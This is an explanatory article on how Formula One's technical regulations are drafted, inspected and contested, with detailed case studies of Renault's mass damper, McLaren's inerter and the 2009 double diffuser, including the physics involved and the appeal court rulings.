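# Formula One's technical rules and the engineers who find loopholes in them

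## How Formula One's technical rules are written, checked and changed

Formula One is the highest class of international single-seater motor racing. Its world championship has up to 24 races a season, called grands prix, and crowns a champion driver and a champion team each year. Each team designs and builds its own car under a long set of technical regulations, which limit the car's dimensions, its materials and the energy that flows to its engine, among other things. Much of the contest is in designing the car, before anyone drives it.

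The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), the world governing body of motor sport, writes and enforces the regulations. A separate business, the Formula One Group, holds the commercial rights. Eleven teams entered the 2026 championship, one more than in the years before, with two cars each. Five manufacturers (Mercedes, Ferrari, Honda, Audi and Red Bull) make the power units, the rulebook's term for the engine and its hybrid electrical system. Some of them also run their own teams and sell power units to rivals.

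Teams fight over very small differences in speed because these add up over a race. A grand prix covers 305 kilometres, or 61 laps of a five-kilometre circuit, so a car that gains a tenth of a second a lap finishes about six seconds ahead of an otherwise equal one. The distance will fall to 290 kilometres in 2027, according to the FIA's *Formula 1 Commission Meeting 21.09.26* (2026). Under the points table in the FIA's *General Regulatory Provisions* (2026), the winner of a full-length race scores 25 points, the runner-up 18, the tenth car 1 and the eleventh nothing. Both of a team's cars benefit from an improvement at every circuit until rivals copy it or the FIA forbids it, so a trick can be worth building even if it will survive for only half a season.

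The teams have far more people to look for such tricks than the FIA has to catch them. Williams had 17 employees when it entered Formula One in 1977, 240 in 1997 and around 650 in 2014, according to RACER's *Population Explosion* (2014). That year Jo Bauer, the FIA's technical delegate (the official in charge of inspecting the cars), led a crew of ten. The FIA's *The Watchmen Part 1* (2014) describes this crew as "a small coterie" up against thousands of people in the teams. The comparison is rough because Williams's 650 were its whole staff, including people who weren't engineers, while the FIA's ten were only the crew who inspected cars at races. But Williams was one of eleven teams, and the teams would still have far more people after any reasonable adjustment.

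### Downforce, the floor and the reference plane

Most of the disputes in Formula One's recent history concern air. A car corners on the grip of its tyres, and the sideways force a tyre can supply grows with the load that presses it onto the road. Adding weight does not help, because a heavier car also needs more force to turn. Downforce, the aerodynamic force that presses the car onto the track, adds load without adding mass. Write m for the car's mass, g for gravity, μ for the tyres' grip coefficient and L for the downforce. The highest speed v at which the car can take a corner of radius r then satisfies

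m v² / r = μ (m g + L)

If the downforce equals the car's weight, the right-hand side doubles, and the car can take the corner about 41 per cent faster than it could with no downforce. The true gain is smaller because a real tyre's coefficient of friction falls slightly as the load rises. Downforce grows with the square of speed, so it matters most in fast corners.

A racing car's wing works like an upside-down aircraft wing. Air flows faster and at lower pressure along its lower face, so the higher pressure above pushes the wing down. The wing also creates drag, which slows the car on the straights. An ideal wing would be steep in the corners and flat on the straights, and engineers have wanted one for as long as cars have had wings. The rules have generally forbidden parts that affect the airflow from moving relative to the car's body, with specific exceptions such as flaps that the driver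 may adjust.

The floor produces downforce at a lower cost in drag. Together with the track it forms a channel. Air that enters at the front has to squeeze through a narrow gap, speeds up, and drops in pressure under a large area of car. At the rear the floor sweeps upwards into the diffuser, where the channel widens, the air slows down and its pressure climbs back towards that of the air behind the car. Suppose the channel has area A₁ at its narrowest point and A₂ at the diffuser's exit, where the air has pressure p₂ and speed v₂. For an idealised flow, without friction or leaks at the sides, the pressure p₁ at the narrow point is

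p₁ = p₂ − ½ ρ v₂² [(A₂/A₁)² − 1]

where ρ is the density of air. The surrounding air more or less fixes p₂. So a taller diffuser, or a floor closer to the ground, means lower pressure under the car and more downforce, up to the point where the air no longer follows the rising surface and breaks away from it. A few centimetres of height at the exit can be worth a great deal, and engineers will go to some trouble to get them.

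The FIA measures height from the car rather than the road, because the gap between the two changes with every bump, with braking and with the fuel on board. The FIA's *Technical Regulations* (2025), which set out the rules for 2026, define height zero as a horizontal plane at the bottom of the "sprung" part of the car, meaning everything that the suspension carries. Older rulebooks call this the reference plane. The definition leaves out the plank, a board under the floor that wears away if the car runs too low. The FIA uses this plane and two others to lay out a grid of coordinates, in which it draws "reference volumes", imaginary boxes that limit where particular pieces of bodywork may lie.

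Teams and inspectors can check drawings against those boxes to a fraction of a millimetre. But downforce depends on the floor's height above the track at 250 kilometres an hour, while officials measure the floor's position relative to the rest of a stationary car.

### From draft to regulation

A change to the rules normally begins in an advisory committee. Separate committees cover technical matters, power units, and sporting, financial, legal and environmental questions. Under the FIA's General Provisions, each committee has a senior FIA representative, who chairs it, a representative of the commercial rights holder, and one from each team or manufacturer concerned. On the Technical Advisory Committee, the teams are typically represented by their technical directors, who run the design of the cars. These directors therefore see a rule in draft before they search it for gaps. They are among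 the people best qualified to point out a weakness, but each has a reason to keep quiet about one that their own team means to use.

A proposal goes next to the Formula One Commission, where the teams vote alongside the FIA and the Formula One Group. According to press accounts, an ordinary majority now requires those two bodies and four of the eleven teams, down from six teams, and a "super majority" requires six teams, down from eight. The FIA and the Formula One Group set the terms of governance until 2030 in the Concorde Governance Agreement. Finally, the World Motor Sport Council, an FIA body, must approve every amendment. For safety changes and corrections of minor errors, the FIA can skip the committees and the Commission and go straight to the Council. However, it needs the power unit manufacturers' prior approval for any substantive change to the power unit rules.

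The rules can change quickly when the parties agree. On 14 November 2025 the Commission discussed refinements to the 2026 rules and sent them to the Council, according to the FIA's *Formula 1 Commission Meeting 14.11.2025* (2025). The new issue of the FIA's *Sporting Regulations* (2025) gives the Council's approval date as 10 December, less than four weeks later. The rules also change during the season. The 2026 technical rules went from issue 14 in October 2025 to issue 19 by 25 June 2026, according to the list in the FIA's *Regulations*. That month the Council approved changes to the sporting, technical and financial rules of the championship already under way, according to Formula 1's *FIA's WMSC ratifies F1 regulatory changes for 2027 and 2028* (2026).

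Disagreement among the teams slows or stops rule changes. Under the previous generation of rules, teams found front-wing profiles, wheel-drum shapes and floor edges that worked against the rules' intent, in part by throwing air outwards around the car. Nikolas Tombazis, who directs the FIA's work on single-seater racing, says the FIA wanted to act at least two years before he spoke about the problem. "We tried, but we didn't have enough support among the teams," he says in GrandPrix247's *Tombazis*. He is defending his own department, but what he describes follows from the voting rules, which give teams that benefit from a loophole a say in whether to close it before the next full rewrite. In *Tombazis open to ADUO changes for 2027* (2026), he calls it "very rare" for eleven teams and five or six manufacturers all to agree on anything.

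### What a technical directive can do

The FIA can act faster by issuing a technical directive, which tells the teams how it interprets a rule or intends to check compliance. A directive doesn't need a committee's recommendation or the Council's approval. The FIA usually sends it in confidence, and it takes effect on the date on the document.

Technical directives lack legal force. Article A1.2.3 of the 2026 FIA General Provisions divides the FIA's supplementary documents into binding and non-binding ones. The binding documents are limited to certain rulings on the cost cap (the limit on what a team may spend), specifications for installing particular components, the paperwork that teams must file, and urgent safety measures. The non-binding documents include technical directives, which are "advisory only", do not form part of the regulations, and may not impose any obligation beyond the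 regulations. The FIA's written answers to a team's questions about its own design are also advisory.

In practice a team takes some risk by ignoring a directive, because the directive indicates what the inspectors will look for and what they are likely to report. But a team that believes the FIA has misread its own rule may run the part anyway and argue its case before the stewards, the officials who first decide whether a car complies. Under Article A9.4.4, the stewards, the FIA's courts and finally the International Court of Appeal decide what the regulations mean, so they can reject the FIA technical department's reading of a rule it wrote. They must interpret the text in a way that furthers the championship's stated objectives.

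### Inspection, protest and appeal

A team must ensure that its car complies fully with the technical regulations throughout a race meeting, and must satisfy the officials that it does. Under the FIA's *2025 Formula 1 Sporting Regulations* (2024), presenting a car for its first inspection counts as an implicit statement that it conforms. A team may not rely on an inspection of its software to show that a mechanical design is legal unless an article expressly provides for it.

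The FIA's 2014 account describes the inspectors' work over a race weekend. By Wednesday lunchtime they had a measuring platform running in the pit lane and a fuel laboratory beside it. Teams could then book private sessions to measure their cars or try parts against the deflection tests, which check how far a component bends under load. Formal inspection began on Thursday, with 30 local scrutineers to help, and for the rest of the weekend the inspectors took fuel samples and checked seals, tyres and software. The private sessions keep teams from failing by accident, and also let them find out before formal inspection how close a part is to the limit.

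Digital scanning has since let inspectors compare cars with their drawings much more precisely. At the Bahrain Grand Prix in April 2025, they scanned spare front-corner assemblies from two cars and the front wing of a third, then compared the scans with the computer drawings the teams had declared, according to the FIA's *Technical Delegate's Report* (2025). They also checked the drawings against the regulations.

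After each race, inspectors check only some cars and some areas of each, chosen at random. At the 2023 United States Grand Prix they checked the planks of four cars and found excessive wear on two, Lewis Hamilton's Mercedes and Charles Leclerc's Ferrari, according to the FIA (2023). Both drivers were disqualified, but the planks on the rest of the field were not checked. In Autosport's *Why the FIA has got tough on F1 car inspections*, Tombazis concedes that the cars are "very difficult to dismantle", that a race weekend leaves almost no time for it, and that on occasion "some things may have happened below our radar". The FIA responded with more thorough inspections and three extra members of staff.

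Rival teams help enforce the rules. Between qualifying and the race, and again after the finish, cars stay under restrictions called parc fermé ("closed park"). According to the FIA's *Parc Life* (2024), this keeps each car in the state in which it competed, so that officials can check it or a competitor can protest against it. A protest requires a €20,000 deposit. The stewards hear protests as well as reports from the technical delegate, and the losing side can usually appeal to the International Court of Appeal for a €5,000 fee and another €20,000 deposit. These sums are trivial for organisations with hundreds of employees. The penalty is normally suspended during an appeal, so a result can stay provisional for weeks.

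Liability under the FIA's General Provisions is strict, so the FIA must show that a team broke a rule, but not that it did so knowingly or carelessly. The standard of proof in the FIA's courts is the judges' "comfortable satisfaction", which lies between the balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

### Loopholes and breaches

The worn planks of 2023 were a breach because the cars exceeded a set limit, whether or not anyone had meant them to. A loophole, by contrast, is a design that satisfies the words of a rule, or passes its test, while defeating its purpose. The security expert Bruce Schneier uses the broader term "hack", which he defines in the Ash Center's *Hacking to harm and heal democracy* as "something that a system permits but is unintended and unanticipated by its designers". One of his examples comes from Formula One.

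In the mid-1970s the rules did not fix the number of wheels on a car, so the British team Tyrrell could legally race one with six. Four small wheels at the front replaced the usual two large ones. They sat low behind the nose, where they disturbed the air less than ordinary front wheels, which stand in the airflow on either side. Tyrrell showed the car to the press in 1975, raced it in 1976 and 1977, and finished first and second with it at the 1976 Swedish Grand Prix.

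The rules limited cars to four wheels from the 1983 season, seven years after the six-wheeled Tyrrell's first race. Tyrrell had chosen to drop the car after 1977, when development of its special small tyres had fallen behind, and six wheels were still legal when Williams tested a car with four driven wheels at the back in 1982. Schneier is therefore wrong to say that the rule-makers "quickly" closed the gap.

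## Renault's mass damper, 2005 to 2006

In September 2005 the Renault team began racing with a loose weight in the nose of each car. The weight sat between two springs in a closed cylinder and moved up and down as the car bounced. Engineers call this a tuned mass damper, and much larger ones reduce sway in skyscrapers. The FIA knew about Renault's damper for ten months before it objected, and by then about seven teams had one.

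### A weight tuned to the bounce

The FIA raised the front wing by 50 millimetres for 2005 to reduce downforce. Teams fitted very stiff front springs to keep the wing as close to the ground as possible, according to Autosport's *Banned F1 tech*, and the front of the car began to bounce. A stiffly sprung car rides largely on its tyres, which flex like springs but absorb little of the motion. Ordinary hydraulic dampers can't help much because they only work when the suspension moves.

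A mass m on a spring of stiffness k bounces at a natural frequency f:

f = (1/2π) √(k/m)

Suppose the front of the car has a mass of 250 kilograms, and the tyres and suspension together have a stiffness of 250,000 newtons per metre. (These are plausible round numbers, not Renault's own.) Then k/m is 1,000, its square root is about 31.6, and the nose bounces about five times a second. At 250 kilometres an hour that is one bounce every 14 metres. For a nine-kilogram weight to bounce at the same frequency, its k/m must also be 1,000, so its springs need a combined stiffness of 9,000 newtons per metre.

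When the nose bounces at this frequency, the weight moves several times as far as the nose and lags about a quarter of a cycle behind it. Its springs therefore push the nose down as it rises and up as it falls, which allows a nine-kilogram weight to restrain 250 kilograms. The cylinder also held damper oil, according to F1 Dictionary's *Renault Mass Damper*, and the oil turned some of the bounce's energy into heat.

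Renault's research group, under Robin Tuluie, tuned the device on a rig that shakes a whole car. The group started with a mass of about ten kilograms and later chose a different weight for each circuit. The extra mass was only a small disadvantage, because cars of the time could easily be built below the 600-kilogram minimum and carried ballast anyway. Engineers would have preferred to put that ballast lower in the car. For 2006 Renault rearranged its gearbox to make room for a second damper at the rear, which helped less than the first.

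Steadying the car improves its grip even without any aerodynamic benefit, because a tyre's coefficient of friction falls as the load on it rises. If the coefficient is 1.7 at a load of 3,000 newtons, 1.6 at 4,000 and 1.5 at 5,000, the tyre can supply 6,400 newtons of sideways force under a steady load of 4,000. If bouncing makes the load swing between 3,000 and 5,000, the tyre can supply 5,100 newtons at one extreme and 7,500 at the other. The average is 6,300, which is 1.6 per cent less than under the steady load.

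The damper also helps aerodynamically. The front wing, like the floor, works better close to the track, but a team has to leave room for the lowest point of the car's bounce. If the nose moves ten millimetres either way and a damper halves that, the team can run the car five millimetres lower on average. Even if the team leaves the height unchanged, the downforce varies less, which makes the car more predictable in corners.

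Estimates of the total gain differ widely. F1Technical's *J-Dampers in Formula One*, by the technical journalist Craig Scarborough, cites an alleged gain of a "couple of tenths" of a second a lap. Tim Wright, who worked in Renault's research department, told Autosport it was "at least a second". Wright was closer to the work, but he adds that the gain varied by circuit and was greatest on bumpy tracks with many kerbs. Neither source gives lap times with and without the device. The lower figure is the safer guess for an ordinary track.

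### The FIA against its own stewards

Renault told the FIA about the damper in a memo of 13 September 2005, in which Pat Symonds, the team's head of engineering, described a "dynamic chassis damper system" to Charlie Whiting of the FIA's technical department. The memo is the first item of evidence listed in the German ruling, which Autosport's *The full decision by the stewards* reproduces. The FIA considered mass dampers legal until July 2006. Other teams copied the idea with less success and, according to RaceFans, began to question whether Renault's was allowed.

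The FIA then reversed its position in a technical directive. The stewards list the directive under 17 July but elsewhere date the change to 21 July. The earlier date fits better with *What F1 has learned from the Citroen 2CV* (2006), which reported on 20 July that Ferrari and Renault already knew they had to change their cars. Whiting cited escalating development of the devices and "recent evidence" that their main purpose was aerodynamic. He argued that this purpose brought them under Article 3.15, the rule against movable aerodynamic devices.

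At the German Grand Prix, Renault forced a ruling by presenting its spare car for inspection with the damper fitted. The technical delegate reported the car as illegal, but on the morning of 28 July the stewards found it legal. They reasoned that no rule specifically prohibited mass dampers and that many teams had used them openly all season. The FIA's representatives accepted that a mass damper could affect the aerodynamics only by letting a team stiffen the suspension and so lower the car, and no rule set a minimum ride height. Renault's data showed that stiffening the ordinary hydraulic dampers had ten times the effect.

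Nobody had challenged those data, but there had been little opportunity to, because the FIA's contrary evidence was confidential and the stewards refused to consider anything that Renault could not see and answer. The stewards accepted that the FIA had good reason to worry about how the devices might develop, and they recorded Renault's agreement to help draft a restriction for 2007. The FIA appealed rather than wait five months for that restriction.

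Renault put the damper back for Friday practice but removed it for the race, since it could have lost points if an appeal succeeded. There was a recent precedent: in 2005 stewards cleared the BAR-Honda team's fuel tank after the San Marino Grand Prix, but the FIA had the decision overturned and the team missed two races, as Autosport's *Stewards deem Renault's mass damper legal* recalls. Before the next race, in Hungary, Renault first heard that it could use the damper without fear of reprisals and then that it had to wait until the court had ruled, according to Pitpass' *D-Day for 'mass dampers'* (2006).

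Four judges heard the case in Paris on 22 August and ruled for the FIA the same day.

### How far "aerodynamic influence" can stretch

Article 3.15 applied to "any specific part of the car influencing its aerodynamic performance". Such a part had to comply with the bodywork rules, be rigidly secured to the sprung part of the car, with no degree of freedom, and remain immobile in relation to it. The mass damper, a weight that slid on springs, could not meet the last two requirements, so the dispute was over whether it counted as a part that influenced aerodynamic performance.

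Renault's expert, Professor Robin Sharp, told the court that the damper's aerodynamic benefit was "small, secondary, and incidental to the main purpose", which was controlling vibration. In the FIA International Court of Appeal's *Appeal against Decision N°8 handed down by the Stewards of the Meeting* (2006), the judges held that the article applied "whatever the benefit may be", so Renault's admission of even a small influence was enough for it to apply. They did not discuss Renault's data or decide what the damper was mainly for, although its purpose had been the basis of the FIA's directive.

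The word "influencing" supports them, since the article set no threshold and did not mention purpose. But almost every moving part of a racing car influences its aerodynamics. Springs and hydraulic dampers control the height and angle of the wings. The brake pedal also moves, and pressing it tips the nose towards the track. If the article covers a sealed part that touches no air because that part affects the car's attitude, it also covers the whole suspension.

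The court avoided that result by treating suspension as a separate category. Article 1.14 defined it as the means by which the wheels are suspended from the body or chassis "by a spring medium", and the judges found that Renault's damper did not qualify. But the words they quoted from Article 3.15 contain no exception for suspension. It has to be implied, because the rules cannot both require suspension and forbid it. The definition also fits ordinary hydraulic dampers badly, since the springs would hold the car up without them.

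Article 3.15 could be read more narrowly because it stood in the chapter on bodywork, which the FIA's *2007 Formula One Technical Regulations* (2007) define as sprung parts "in contact with the external air stream". If the article covered only such parts, it would not apply to a weight sealed inside the nose. But the drafters wrote "any specific part of the car" when they could have used the defined word "bodywork", which counts against this reading.

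The most workable distinction between Renault's device and a hydraulic damper is mechanical. A hydraulic damper connects a wheel to the body and resists movement between them, while Renault's weight was connected only to the body. The ruling is defensible as a decision about what counts as part of the suspension, but as a general test of aerodynamic influence it would forbid most of the car. The article's breadth made it useful to the FIA, which later applied it to wings that bend at speed.

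The FIA may have been more worried about safety and movable ballast than about aerodynamics. Scarborough traces those fears to teams putting a considerable weight in a detachable nose and possibly moving on to heavier, more complex versions. In his account, the FIA chose the aerodynamic argument as its best legal course.

The judges also remarked that Renault had never obtained an official clarification under Article 2.4. Symonds's memo and ten months of tolerance did not amount to approval. The article's 2007 text required a team asking about a new design to supply a full description and drawings, and to explain how it would improve performance and what further developments might follow.

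### The inerter, which stayed legal

McLaren had by then been racing a device with a related effect for more than a year. Malcolm Smith, an engineer at Cambridge, had arrived at it from the theory of electrical circuits. In the usual analogy a spring corresponds to an inductor, a damper to a resistor and a mass to a capacitor. But a capacitor has two terminals, and a mass has only one point that can move freely. The missing component would have two ends and resist their relative acceleration:

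F = b (a₁ − a₂)

Here F is the force, a₁ and a₂ are the accelerations of the two ends, and b is the strength of the effect, measured in kilograms. Smith called the device an inerter and published the idea in 2002.

One version has a small flywheel on a threaded rod. Squeezing the ends together spins the flywheel, which resists being sped up or slowed down. If the flywheel's moment of inertia is J and the rod moves a distance p for each turn, then

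b = J (2π/p)²

A 0.3-kilogram disc with a radius of 25 millimetres, on a rod that travels ten millimetres a turn, gives b a value of about 37 kilograms. The inerter's great advantage over a mass damper is that it supplies the inertia without the mass, as *Implementation of the KDamper concept using disc springs* (2017) also points out. Scarborough estimates that McLaren's whole unit weighed about three kilograms and gained two tenths of a second a lap, the same gain he estimates for Renault's damper.

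McLaren obtained exclusive rights to the inerter in Formula One and invented the name "J-damper" to mislead rivals. Kimi Räikkönen won the inerter's first race, the 2005 Spanish Grand Prix, according to the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Professor Malcolm Smith's inerter raced in Formula One*. McLaren won ten of the season's last 15 races, including Spain, but the car was also fast for other reasons, so it is hard to tell from the wins how much the inerter contributed.

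Under the court's reading of "influencing", an inerter is hard to distinguish from a mass damper. It steadies the car, which affects the downforce, and its flywheel spins. But the inerter was mounted between the suspension rockers, the pivoting arms that carry the wheels' movement to the springs. Sam Michael, then technical director of Williams, considered inerters "fully legal because they are part of the suspension system".

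Renault tried to have McLaren's J-damper banned. An engineer who joined from McLaren in September 2006 showed new colleagues a drawing of the device, and Renault mistook it for a spinning mass damper. Renault asked the FIA about such a system without naming McLaren, and the FIA replied that it would be illegal. McLaren's device worked differently, so the answer did not apply to it. F1Technical's *The full WMSC decision on Renault* (2007) reproduces the World Motor Sport Council's finding that Renault had broken the sporting code by using confidential information. The council imposed no penalty, partly because Renault had thoroughly misunderstood the drawing.

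Inerters became standard equipment and stayed legal until the end of 2021. The FIA's *2022 Formula 1 Technical Regulations* (2021) prohibited them by name, along with mass dampers. Under these rules, the position and angular velocity of the rockers must determine the state of the suspension. A spring responds to position and a damper to velocity, so both remain legal, but an inerter responds to acceleration. The rules define a mass damper, without reference to aerodynamics, as a mass or system that can move relative to the sprung part of the car and either has no other function or moves more than it safely needs to for that function. The second condition stops a team from loosely mounting a necessary component to serve as the weight. The FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026) keeps both bans.

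### Renault without the damper

Renault finished only fifth and sixth in Germany, while Ferrari came first and second. *Mass dampers to return* (2006) blamed much of this on the missing damper, and noted that McLaren and Honda had done well on Michelin tyres, the make Renault used. The Michelins were therefore unlikely to have been bad for every car, but Renault could still have chosen the wrong ones for its car. The team evidently suspected more than one cause. According to Autosport's *Renault rely on developments in Hungary*, its plans for the next race included a new tyre choice and an older version of the rear suspension as well as the damper's return.

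That result is a poor measure of the damper's value for other reasons too. Renault had designed the 2006 car with mass dampers in mind, so removing them at short notice probably lost the team more performance than the dampers had originally gained. Ferrari had also used mass dampers, so the gap between the two teams reflects at most how much more Renault lost than Ferrari. Scarborough observes in *The 2006 Technical Review (part II)* that the contest between them later in the season depended largely on their tyres, which came from different makers.

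Renault won both championships anyway, and its driver Fernando Alonso beat Ferrari's Michael Schumacher by 13 points. In 2007 the team fell to third, but by then Alonso had left for McLaren and Michelin had left the sport, so Renault had to learn to use Bridgestone tyres.

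## The double diffuser, 2009

For the 2009 season the FIA rewrote the bodywork rules to make overtaking easier. It aimed to halve the cars' downforce, partly by shrinking the diffuser. Brawn, Toyota and Williams added a second diffuser above the permitted one and supplied it with air through openings that were not visible from directly below. Their rivals appealed, lost and copied the design, which stayed legal until the end of 2010.

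### A plan to halve the downforce

A car that follows another closely through a corner runs in disturbed air from the car ahead, which makes its wings and floor less effective. In *F1's last brave-new-rules world*, Straw reports that Sam Michael of Williams put the loss at 20 to 30 per cent of the downforce in a fast corner. The following driver has to drop back and then starts the next straight too far behind to attack.

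In the autumn of 2006 the teams' engineers met to discuss the problem. Charlie Whiting of the FIA chaired the meeting, listened to hours of conflicting opinions and concluded that a much smaller group would get further. He asked Ferrari, Renault and McLaren for one engineer each. Ferrari sent Rory Byrne, McLaren sent Paddy Lowe, and Renault sent Pat Symonds, who had written the team's memo about the mass damper. This Overtaking Working Group had a budget of half a million euros.

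Saward (2008) describes the group's method in *Applying science and commonsense to overtaking*. The group had Pedro de la Rosa, a McLaren test driver, try to pass another car into the first corner in the team's simulator. With the downforce of a 2006 car, he needed to be two seconds a lap faster than the car ahead. Halving the downforce reduced that to 1.5 seconds. The group then aimed to cut it to one second by altering the wake and making the following car less sensitive to it. It tested the changes in a wind tunnel with two quarter-scale models, one behind the other. The teams accepted its proposals in October 2007.

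The new diffuser began at the rear axle, 330 millimetres further back than the old one. It could be 1,000 millimetres wide, 175 high and 350 long. Its sides were taller than before, but its total volume was smaller because the tall central section had been narrowed. In 2008 that section was 300 millimetres wide and up to 400 high, according to a January 2009 RaceFans article. Under the new rules only a strip 150 millimetres wide could be that tall, and it was meant for the rear crash structure.

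### Two heights of floor

Article 3.12.7 of the FIA's *2009 F1 Technical Regulations* (2008) sets the height limit. Between the rear wheel centre line, which runs through the rear axle, and a point 350 millimetres behind it, bodywork "visible from beneath the car" may be no more than 175 millimetres above the reference plane. The limit does not cover a part that something lower hides from view.

Under the article's next sentence, a vertical cross-section of the diffuser, whether lengthwise or crosswise, should form "one continuous line which is visible from beneath the car". A slot in the diffuser would interrupt that line. The article allows one break, for the device that starts the engine, and ends by requiring the surfaces in this area to be solid, rigid and impervious.

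A team that wanted to let air through to a second diffuser therefore had to do it ahead of the axle, where other articles governed the floor. Article 3.12.1 required everything visible from below in that region to lie on one of two levels. A central strip, between 300 and 500 millimetres wide, lay on the reference plane, and the floor on either side lay on the "step plane", 50 millimetres higher. Article 3.12.3 required a vertical wall, called a transition, to join the edge of the strip to the higher floor, except at any point where no step-plane surface was visible vertically above the strip's edge.

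The central strip of the car's floor sat five centimetres lower than the floor on either side, and for most of the car's length a low wall closed off the step between them. Just ahead of the rear axle, the three teams shaped the edges so that the side floor ended where the strip began, with no overlap. From directly below, the floor still looked unbroken, but no side floor lay above the strip's edge, so the teams could leave out the wall. Air under the side floor could then flow inwards through the step and over the top of the strip.

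From there the air entered a channel above the ordinary diffuser. The channel's roof could be more than 175 millimetres above the reference plane because the lower diffuser hid it from below.

Other articles still restricted the upper deck. It could be only 25 millimetres taller than the lower one over most of its width, and this added about 10 per cent to the exit area, according to Autosport's *Technical analysis*. Toyota also built a taller section into the narrow strip intended for the crash structure. Even 10 per cent is useful, because in the idealised equation for a diffuser, the drop in pressure is proportional to (A₂/A₁)² − 1. If the exit area A₂ is three times the area A₁ at the narrowest point, this equals 8. Enlarging the exit by 10 per cent raises it to 9.9, an increase of 24 per cent for the same exit speed, though the real gain is smaller.

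The second deck may also have helped keep air flowing along the diffuser's surface. A diffuser that rises 175 millimetres over a length of 350 has an average slope of about 27 degrees, and air easily breaks away from such a steep surface. According to Autosport's *Why Brawn's F1 fairytale is unlikely to be repeated in 2026*, the double diffuser solved this problem, which had affected single-deck versions.

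Brawn got the idea from Honda, which owned the team until it withdrew from Formula One in December 2008. The team's chief executive, Nick Fry, wrote in his memoirs that Honda engineer Saneyuki Minegawa proposed it after reading the rules in English, his second language. Autosport's *Banned* recounts this and mentions a rumour that engineers who changed teams took the idea to Toyota and Williams.

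### What Brawn offered in 2008

Ross Brawn, who joined Honda in late 2007 and later bought the team, said in 2009 that he had offered his rivals rules that would have prevented the double diffuser. In Autosport's *Brawn tabled diffuser 'fix' last year* (2009), he dates the offer to a March 2008 meeting of technical directors, who rejected it. He told them the rules needed simplifying but did not mention the design his team had in mind, "because I'm not going to tell people what we're doing".

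The journalist Mark Hughes writes in *MPH* that six weeks into the team's study, its design already had 80 per cent of the downforce of the 2007 Honda, far above the 50 per cent the FIA hoped for. Brawn reported the figure to the other teams, who thought it merely showed how bad the 2007 Honda had been. The rule change needed unanimous support, and BMW and Renault refused. Hughes guesses that they were protecting discoveries of their own, such as the space Renault had found for a vertical vane ahead of the sidepod.

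Brawn probably made the offer. He had an interest in saying so, because his rivals were trying to have his cars disqualified at the time. But he described a specific meeting whose other participants could have contradicted him, and Hughes names the two teams that refused. Minutes quoted in the later appeal judgment also show that the teams' technical group discussed recovering lost downforce in March 2008, although the quoted passage does not mention Brawn. In Autosport's *Briatore criticism dismissed by Brawn*, Renault's team principal, Flavio Briatore, complained that Brawn should have come forward "three months ago". That complaint was about the winter before the season, so it does not conflict with an offer made in March 2008.

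The warning was of limited use to the other teams because Brawn withheld the example that would have made it convincing. He said he would argue for the good of the sport in the 12 to 18 months before work on a car began, and pursue his team's interests once it was designing the car. But according to Hughes, work on the 2009 car had begun in September 2007, so the two periods already overlapped when Brawn made his offer. The FIA later tried to find loopholes in draft rules itself before publishing them. Under the present voting rules, two teams alone could no longer block such a change.

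### The case against the gaps

Ferrari, Renault and Red Bull protested against all three designs before the first race of 2009, in Australia. The stewards rejected the protests on 26 March, and each of the three teams appealed over each design, making nine appeals. McLaren and BMW supported the appeals. The FIA, which had appealed against its own stewards over the mass damper, this time defended the stewards' decisions, alongside Brawn, Toyota and Williams. Five judges heard the case in Paris on 14 April and dismissed all the appeals the next day. F1Technical's *Full diffuser decision of the FIA Court of Appeal* (2009) reproduces the judges' reasons.

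The appellants argued that the waiver in Article 3.12.3 was meant for the front of the car, where the central strip extends ahead of the side floors. The judges found nothing in the text to limit it to the front. The appellants also took the article's singular wording, "a vertical transition", to mean one unbroken wall. The judges replied that the next article uses the plural, that a car needs a wall on each side of the strip, and that the appellants had used several themselves. Ferrari admitted at the hearing that it had done so, and called its earlier cars a tolerated technical violation, less serious because the extra gaps were at the front.

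A stronger argument relied on Article 3.12.5, which required the parts on the two planes, "in addition to the transition between the two planes", to produce continuous and impervious surfaces. The FIA conceded that the gaps would break this rule if the strip, the side floors and the walls together counted as one surface. Brawn's lawyers argued that a line running from one surface to the next could connect them "continuously" even if they were on different planes. The judges rejected this because it would make every part of the car, and everything touching it, continuous. But they agreed with the FIA that the article applied to each surface separately. This made a hole in a wall illegal but a space between two walls legal, which the judges called "the necessary result" of the rules as written.

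Article 3.12.5 also permitted "fully enclosed holes" in the strip and the side floors, provided that no part of the car was visible through them. The appellants argued that the gaps were holes that did not qualify. "Anyone with a command of English will tell you it is a hole," Ferrari's lawyer, Nigel Tozzi, told the court, according to *Diffusers legal*. The judges held that a space between surfaces was not a hole in any of them, so the teams did not need the exception. They also dismissed the argument about height, because Article 3.12.7 covered only visible bodywork and nobody had shown that any visible part was too high.

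Red Bull also accused Brawn of assuming "infinite precision" to circumvent the intention of a rule. A sentence at the start of Article 3 allowed teams to assume infinite precision for certain dimensions, which meant treating them as exact, but not for that purpose. A car's legality could therefore depend on its team's intentions. However, the FIA said that its inspectors had found no car that relied on infinite precision, and Red Bull could not prove otherwise.

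### How much the purpose counted

Article 3 also opened with a statement that one of its purposes was to minimise the harm a car's wake does to a following car. The appellants argued that the double diffuser defeated this purpose and the work of the Overtaking Working Group. The FIA produced minutes from March 2008 in which Whiting had explained that the statement was a safeguard to let the FIA change the rules if the teams regained their 2006 downforce, and was not meant to punish anyone.

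The judges gave the purpose very little weight. They called the working group an advisory body with no power to make rules. They could use the opening statement to interpret an ambiguous rule, but it was too general to enforce by itself, and they could not "depart from or ignore the unambiguous text" to give effect to it. They considered most of Article 3.12 unambiguous. They added that nobody had submitted conclusive evidence that the double diffuser made the wake worse, and that some evidence suggested the opposite.

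The weakest part of this reasoning is the claim that the text was unambiguous. Article 3.12.5 uses the plural "surfaces", which supports the court, but the singular "the transition", which suggests a single barrier between the two levels. Both readings are reasonable. If the judges had accepted that, their own principle would have allowed them to consider the rule's purpose.

The appellants would still have needed evidence about the wake. The opening statement mentioned only the wake, so showing that the double diffuser increased downforce was not enough. Cooper reports in *The revolution* that Lowe, whose team supported the appeals, later said the diffuser's effect on overtaking "wasn't something that was studied". Williams had run computer simulations that found no difference, but Lowe did not trust them because errors in such simulations build up towards the rear of the car and are worse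 still behind it. The working group had already shown how to test a wake with two models in a wind tunnel, but the appellants brought no comparable results to court.

The court had been just as literal in 2006, when it ruled against Renault's mass damper. The damper was a sealed weight with a small aerodynamic effect, but the word "influencing" was broad enough to make it illegal. Renault lost again in 2009, when the court ruled that a large hidden diffuser was legal because the rule's wording, "visible from beneath the car", was too narrow to cover it.

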